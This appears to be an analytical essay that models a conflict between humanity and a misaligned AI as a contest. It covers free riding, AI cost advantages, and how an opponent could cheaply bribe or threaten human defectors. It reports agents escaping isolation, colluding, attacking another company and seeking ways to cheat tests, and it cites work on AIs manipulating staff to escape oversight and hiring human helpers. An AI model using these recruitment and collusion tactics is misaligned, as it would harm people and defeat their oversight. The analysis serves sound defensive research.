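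By the earlier estimates of the value of life and of AI, the spoils of victory would make up only about 0.6% of what an average person stood to gain. The 99 blocs would need 1% to reach the united side's 99% chance of winning. Even so, if the blocs divided the spoils entirely according to effort, their chance with linear costs would rise from 50% to 81%. But they would have to measure one another's efforts, agree on the shares before the conflict and trust the winners to honour them.

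A group can also share the costs of effort instead of the prize. If a group of N members splits the total cost equally, each member bears only 1/N of the cost of his or her own effort, which has the same effect as multiplying the stake by N. Nitzan and Ueda (2018), in *Selective incentives and intragroup heterogeneity in collective contests*, found that such a scheme can produce the best level of effort for the group if all members value the prize equally. If they don't, no rule based only on contributions can do this. Under equal sharing, members who care more than average work too hard at the others' expense, and those who care less do too little.

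A global coalition would have this problem, because people disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much they would give up to be safe from it. Its members would also need somebody to collect the money. *A Tragic Solution to the Collective Action Problem* (Nieva, 2020) adds an enforcer to the model. When members value the prize equally, the enforcer makes full cost sharing possible, and the group becomes more likely to win.

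Governments already share costs when they use taxes to pay soldiers or safety researchers. They can also conscript people, fine those who shirk, or offer side rewards such as pensions and tax relief, none of which requires a prize that the winners can divide. Punishment increased contributions in experiments, but it creates its own free-rider problem, because the punisher pays for it and the whole group benefits.

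Governments have largely solved free riding within their own borders, which removes most of the harm it does to humanity's odds, even if governments don't cooperate with one another. With quadratic costs, those odds would fall by a factor of about 89,000 if humanity were divided into 8 billion individuals, but by a factor of only about 14 if it were divided into 200 equal countries, each united internally.

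### Different costs on the two sides

So far, people and the AI have had the same cost curve, but in practice they probably would not. A person has only 24 hours in a day, while an AI may be able to run more copies of itself or use more computing power at nearly the same cost per unit. Suppose that each unit of effort costs the AI 1, while *a* units cost a human bloc *a*² in total. The bloc's first units then cost less than the AI's, but its later ones cost more.

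The value of the prize then affects the odds, unlike when both sides have the same constant α and value victory equally. A more valuable prize makes both sides put in more effort, but only the human side's marginal cost rises as it does so. The table gives the blocs' chance of winning a public prize. In the last row, the AI can supply at most 100 units of effort.

| Worth of victory to each bloc and to the AI | Divided blocs | United blocs |
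|---|---|---|
| 990 | 32% | 87% |
| 99,000 | 8% | 32% |
| 99,000, with the AI limited to 100 units | 88% | 97% |

If both sides had quadratic costs, the blocs would win 91% of the time when divided and 99% when united, whatever victory was worth. Constant costs give the AI an advantage that even complete human unity does not remove, and this advantage is greatest for high-stakes prizes such as survival. But it lasts only while the AI can keep expanding, which requires chips, electricity and access to data centres. In this example, a limit on any of these would help people more than uniting the blocs would.

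AI labour is already available in large amounts at a fixed price per unit, up to a limit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident at OpenAI that produced far more material than METR's three investigators could read. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days to have OpenAI's models analyse the material. The price per unit stayed the same, but OpenAI limited how quickly METR could use the models, and METR had to ask it to raise those limits.

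People could use aligned AI in a conflict too, as Christiano assumes they would. That would reduce the misaligned AI's cost advantage, but cheap AI labour would also make free riding a more serious problem for the human side, because it would bring the human α closer to 0, where being numerous helps least. If both sides could buy all the effort they wanted at the same constant price, the 99 blocs would still win 99% of the time if united, but only 50% if divided.

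### Would the AIs be united?

Free riding could also weaken an AI made up of many agents. If its side were as divided internally as each human bloc, the two disadvantages would cancel out, and 8 billion people each deciding alone would win 91% of the time with quadratic costs, instead of 0.1%. In the model, whether AI agents work for one another therefore matters as much as whether people do.

Copies of an AI might free ride less than people do. People free ride because effort takes time or money they want for themselves. An agent that wants only its group's victory has no private use for that time or money. But copies of the same model still have separate interests if each wants a high score on its own task or serves a different user.

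*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents of this second kind. Three language models were asked to write strategies for games in which everyone does better if enough players cooperate, but each player gains by leaving the cooperation to others. Half the strategies were meant to be selfish and half to serve the group. A population of 512 simulated users then tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more.

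Selfish strategies took over in large groups. In a game where players contributed to a shared fund, groups of 4 achieved 65% of the possible gains from cooperation by the end, while groups of 64 achieved 4%. Part of the reason is that the fund doubled each contribution and divided it among all the players, so players in larger groups got back less of their own contribution. But large groups also did worse in a game where every player received the full benefit if at least half contributed. In that game, groups of 4 achieved 57% of the possible gains and groups of 64 achieved 23%.

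These results show that AIs working for different people can free ride on a large scale. They reveal less about misaligned AIs with a shared goal, because half of the strategies were instructed to be selfish and the agents could not communicate.

Earlier experiments had also found big differences between models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a game in which they could reward or punish one another. Agents based on OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, contributed about 5 of their 20 tokens on average. Those based on Llama 3.3, which was not trained this way, contributed almost 19, about as many as people had in a similar experiment. These models are now old. The reasoning models also differed from one another, and one version of o3-mini produced no free riders.

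Models do not necessarily cooperate more when they believe they are playing with copies of themselves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models that their opponent in a contribution game was the same model, although it was a different one. This led GPT-4o to contribute about 2 points fewer out of 10 when both players were told to put the common good first, and 3 points more when both were told to be selfish. With reworded instructions, nearly all such differences fell below 1 point, so the original effect may have come more from the wording than from any loyalty to copies.

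The incident that METR investigated is better evidence about agents with a common aim. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on another company. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score. Any method they found would have helped them all, so they were in effect working for a public prize.

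The agents shared the work in ways that a group of free riders would not. Some organised others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective". METR concluded that they reached several goals that an agent working alone probably would not have. But recruiters often looked for agents that had little left to lose, and sometimes pressured them. Even selfish members may contribute when they have almost nothing to lose, so these sacrifices are weaker evidence of unity than they first appear.

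The agents also duplicated one another's work, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. They did not find a general way to cheat the test during the period METR examined, and METR could not determine how much of their cooperation had helped. The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can organise themselves without instructions when they share a goal, but they were far from acting as a single agent. It does not show whether they would have kept working together if success had benefited some of them more than others.

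## Whether an opponent can buy off members one at a time

A united group is hard to beat, so its opponent may try to break it up by paying members to leave. The payments can be small when the prize is public, because a member who leaves still enjoys the full prize if the others win.

### The price of one defection

Suppose that each of a group's 99 members values victory at 100. The group has a 60% chance of winning, and each defection lowers that chance by half a percentage point. Defecting therefore reduces a member's own expected value by 0.5, so an opponent can buy the member off with any payment above 0.5. If defecting also saves the member effort worth 0.2, any payment above 0.3 is enough. The whole group's expected loss from each defection is 49.5, of which 49 falls on the other 98 members.

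If the opponent makes every member this offer and they all accept, the group's chance of winning falls to 10.5%. Ignoring any effort saved, each member ends up with about 11 (10.5 from that chance and 0.5 from the payment) instead of 60. Yet no member would gain by refusing alone, since one loyal member raises the chance only to 11%. The opponent pays about 50 in all, which is worthwhile if it values victory at more than 100, even though victory is worth 9,900 to the group.

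The price is this low because the group can't exclude a defector from the prize. If members were fighting for money and defectors got none of it, a member who left would lose the whole 60 they expected. In this respect, a coalition fighting for survival is easier to undermine than one fighting for oil.

By the earlier estimates, an official or engineer whose defection lowered humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would personally lose about $100,000, while the world's 8 billion people would lose $800 trillion in total. Concern for others therefore greatly raises the bribe needed. Someone who values a stranger's life at a millionth of their own would want about $800 million to defect.

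Members of a united group often work harder than their own stake in victory justifies, and some would leave without being paid to if they could. To win them over, the opponent has to offer enough to outweigh whatever keeps them in the group, such as loyalty or fear of punishment.

### Offers to everyone at once

Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) analyses the general form of this problem. One buyer makes offers to many agents, and each agent's welfare depends on what the others agree to. In the basic version, the offers are public and binding, and each agent accepts if accepting is at least as good for them as refusing, given that everyone else accepts. The buyer therefore has to compensate each agent only for the harm they suffer from their own acceptance, not for the harm done by other agents' acceptances.

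Segal found that when agreements hurt those who refuse, the buyer makes at least as many agreements as would be best for everyone involved, including the buyer, and often more. His examples are voters who sell their votes to someone with a bad policy, and workers who each promise an employer not to join a union that would have raised all their wages. Talking to one another would not help the 99 members, because accepting is best for each of them whatever the others do. For the same reason, the opponent could make its offers in secret.

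A buyer who can make each deal depend on everyone's replies can do even better. According to Segal, this buyer chooses the outcome with the largest total gain and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. If the opponent of the 99 valued victory at 1,000, it would charge each member up to 49 for not buying the other 98, instead of buying any defections.

Segal considered such schemes unrealistic in large groups because they require the buyer to react to a single refusal. If each of 99 people has a 1% chance of failing to reply for some unrelated reason, all of them reply only 37% of the time. With 10,000 people, a complete set of replies practically never happens. Each agent in a very large group therefore treats the total number of acceptances as fixed, and the buyer can ignore the harm this total causes agents.

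This also rules out one defense for a large group, a pledge to stay loyal that takes effect only if every member signs. Such a pledge would make every signature decisive, but among millions of people some signatures will always be missing. A group of a few governments could use it more easily.

### Offers one after another

In *Contracts and externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2006) gave the agents an advantage that Segal did not, by assuming that agents never accept a bad offer merely because they failed to coordinate on refusing it. In their model, refusing becomes less attractive as more of the other agents sign.

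An invented example shows why the buyer can still succeed. Three agents get 30 each if all of them stay free, 20 each if two do, and 10 if only one does. Each signature is worth 24 to the buyer, who approaches the agents in turn and cannot return to anyone who has refused. The first agent holds out for 30 because, if she refused, the other two signatures would cost the buyer 50 and be worth only 48. The buyer pays her 30 and loses 6 on her signature. The second agent then accepts 10, because if she refused, the buyer would pay the third agent 20 and she would be the only free agent, with 10. The third agent also accepts 10. The buyer pays 50 in total, although the three agents would have had 90 between them if they had all stayed free.

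Genicot and Ray found the same pattern in the general case. The buyer begins with good offers to several agents at once, then approaches the rest one by one on terms close to the worst they could get by refusing. If the buyer can return to agents who have refused, the agents can sometimes hold out for a while, and for longer if everyone is patient. But all of them eventually accept, and they end up worse off than if they had stayed free.

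A binding agreement would protect these agents, but talking alone is not enough. If the three in the example could commit to signing together or not at all, they would demand at least 90 for signatures worth 72 to the buyer, and there would be no deal. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, studied a more cautious buyer, who expects agents to coordinate against him where they can. This buyer does best by ranking the agents and winning them over in order, starting with one who will accept no matter what the others do.

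In the three-agent example, an agent who signs is safe from what happens to the others. The example therefore applies better to an AI that can protect its helpers than to one whose helpers would share everyone else's fate.

### Bribes that never have to be paid

Large groups usually leave decisions to a few people, such as a cabinet or a company's board. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider may be able to buy their decision for almost nothing, even though each of them has more influence than an ordinary member and so might seem expensive to bribe.

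His example is a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours, who decide by majority vote. Each neighbour would lose 100 if the sale went through. The developer offers each of them a penny for voting yes, plus 100 if that vote is decisive. A neighbour whose vote makes no difference gains a penny by voting yes, and one whose vote is decisive is fully compensated, so all three vote yes. Since two votes would have been enough, none of the three was decisive, and the developer pays three pennies in total while the neighbours lose 300.

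The scheme works for a committee of any size that does not require unanimity. Dal Bó assumes that the buyer can see how everyone voted and will keep his word, that voters care only about the outcome and the money, and that they cannot make binding agreements with one another. Discussing the vote does not help them, because each does best by voting yes whatever the others do. The table shows what it costs to buy the three neighbours' decision when these conditions change.

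| Conditions | Cost of buying the decision |
|---|---|
| Buyer can pay extra for decisive votes | almost nothing |
| Votes are secret, so buyer can pay only for the result | 200 |
| Votes are public, and voting yes costs a voter 20 in shame or lost support | 60 |
| Votes are public, and voting yes costs a voter 300 in shame or lost support | 800 |
| Members can switch to unanimity if all of them agree | 100 |
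| Any one member can impose unanimity | 300 |

Public voting exposes members to shame but also lets the buyer see which votes were decisive. Dal Bó therefore recommends secret votes unless members answer to well-informed people who will punish a bad vote severely. Letting any member require a unanimous vote prevents the buyer from profiting at the group's expense, but it also gives everyone a veto. The most effective protection is for the voters to sign a contract before the buyer arrives, under which anyone who votes yes must pay those who vote no. That requires money and a way to enforce the contract, which Dal Bó suggests political parties can partly provide.

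Dal Bó thinks cheap bribes of this kind might help explain why American interest groups seem to receive political benefits worth thousands of times what they spend. The figures fit his model, but they would also make sense if politicians had wanted to grant many of those benefits anyway.

### People who work for an AI

Writers on AI takeover have long expected a misaligned AI to try to recruit human allies by paying them, threatening them or promising to treat them well once it is in charge. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, warn that an AI used inside the company that built it might manipulate employees to escape oversight.

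Persuasion may not require payment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and he was later caught in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. The chatbot had no plan of its own, so the case is evidence that software can influence a vulnerable person, but not that an AI can recruit helpers for a purpose.

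AI systems can also hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 jobs on an online marketplace built for this. About a third were posted through software connections, although people may have been behind many of them. The median pay was $25 per worker. Workers saw only a description of the task and could not reliably tell whether their employer was a person or an AI.

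In the contest model, members demand compensation for the harm that defecting does to their own chance of survival, but a worker who doesn't know there is a conflict will ask only for the usual wage. That worker thinks the job is harmless, so they would not ask for more even if they valued survival more or cared more about strangers. Such workers are probably easier to recruit than people who knowingly change sides, but they are less useful for anything that would look suspicious.

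### Whether people would believe an AI's promises

A worker paid in advance doesn't need to trust the buyer, and Mehta and Deshkumar note that a marketplace reduces the need for trust by holding the money until the work is done. An AI's promise about how it will treat people after it wins is much harder to believe, because by then it may have no use for its helpers and no court could make it keep its word. Dal Bó assumes that the buyer keeps its promises, and defends this by imagining a company that will deal with many committees over the years and wants a good reputation. An AI that needs to win only once has less reason to care about its reputation afterwards.

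Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses the opposite case, in which people offer to pay misaligned AIs for their help. It argues that people have to offer an AI more because the AI would doubt that they will keep their side of the bargain. The same must be true of an AI's promises to people. If the 99 members think there is a one in ten chance that the opponent will pay, it has to promise each of them more than 5 instead of 0.5. That is still far less than the 49.5 that the group loses from each defection.

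A promise of safety can be tempting even if it is barely credible. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched and people expect to die if the AI wins. A 2% chance that the AI will spare its helpers then reduces a helper's risk of death by about one percentage point. This roughly offsets the helper's own loss from a defection that lowers everyone's chance of survival by one percentage point.

Threats also work only if members believe them. The opponent doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, but any member who reports it instead of giving in warns everyone else.

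### Raising the price

The law can make defectors take account of the harm they do to others. In the group of 99, an expected penalty of 49 would raise the price of a defection to 49.5, which is the harm it does to the whole group, including the defector. If the group catches one defector in ten, the penalty has to be 490. The opponent would then gain from buying defections only if it valued victory more than the whole group does.

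Existing law deals better with helpers who know what they are helping to do. Krook explains that under UK law, someone who encourages a crime can be punished as if they had committed it, but an AI cannot because it is not a legal person. A human helper's liability probably depends on what they knew. Krook proposes holding users and hired workers liable for commonly known risks even if they intended no harm. This would give workers a reason to ask questions, but it might also punish people an AI had deceived. Marketplaces could also screen jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, with only one false alarm, but the marketplace had no such screening.

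Penalties also deter less when members expect their group to lose. Suppose the group of 99 will impose a penalty of 20 on every defector, but only if it wins. If everyone else is loyal, the expected penalty is about 12, so a bribe of 5 fails. But if everyone else has defected, it is only about 2, so the same bribe succeeds. Communication does help here, because members who are confident of one another's loyalty have good reason to stay.

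Social disapproval can deter members from being bought off without the help of courts, even when one person's choice has no effect on the result. In Dal Bó's model with public votes, the price of the neighbours' decision is three times the shame of a yes vote until that shame exceeds 200. Up to that point, their losses from the sale itself don't affect the price. A coalition that relies on its members' fear of losing may therefore be easier to buy than one whose members would be ashamed to help the other side.

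Another reply is that the dead can't spend money. Suppose members can spend a bribe only if their own side wins. If everyone else has defected, the chance of being alive to spend it is only 10.5%, so each member will want about 4.8 instead of 0.5. For the same reason, Dal Bó's scheme fails when a yes vote would mean certain death, because no payment could compensate the person who cast the decisive vote. But most defections would raise the defector's own risk only slightly, and people often accept money for small risks. Someone who expects to die whatever happens has little use for money, but also little reason to keep fighting.

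People could use the same tactic against the AI's side. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to prefer, say, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such an AI were misaligned, people could often pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a modest but likely payment to a small chance of taking over.
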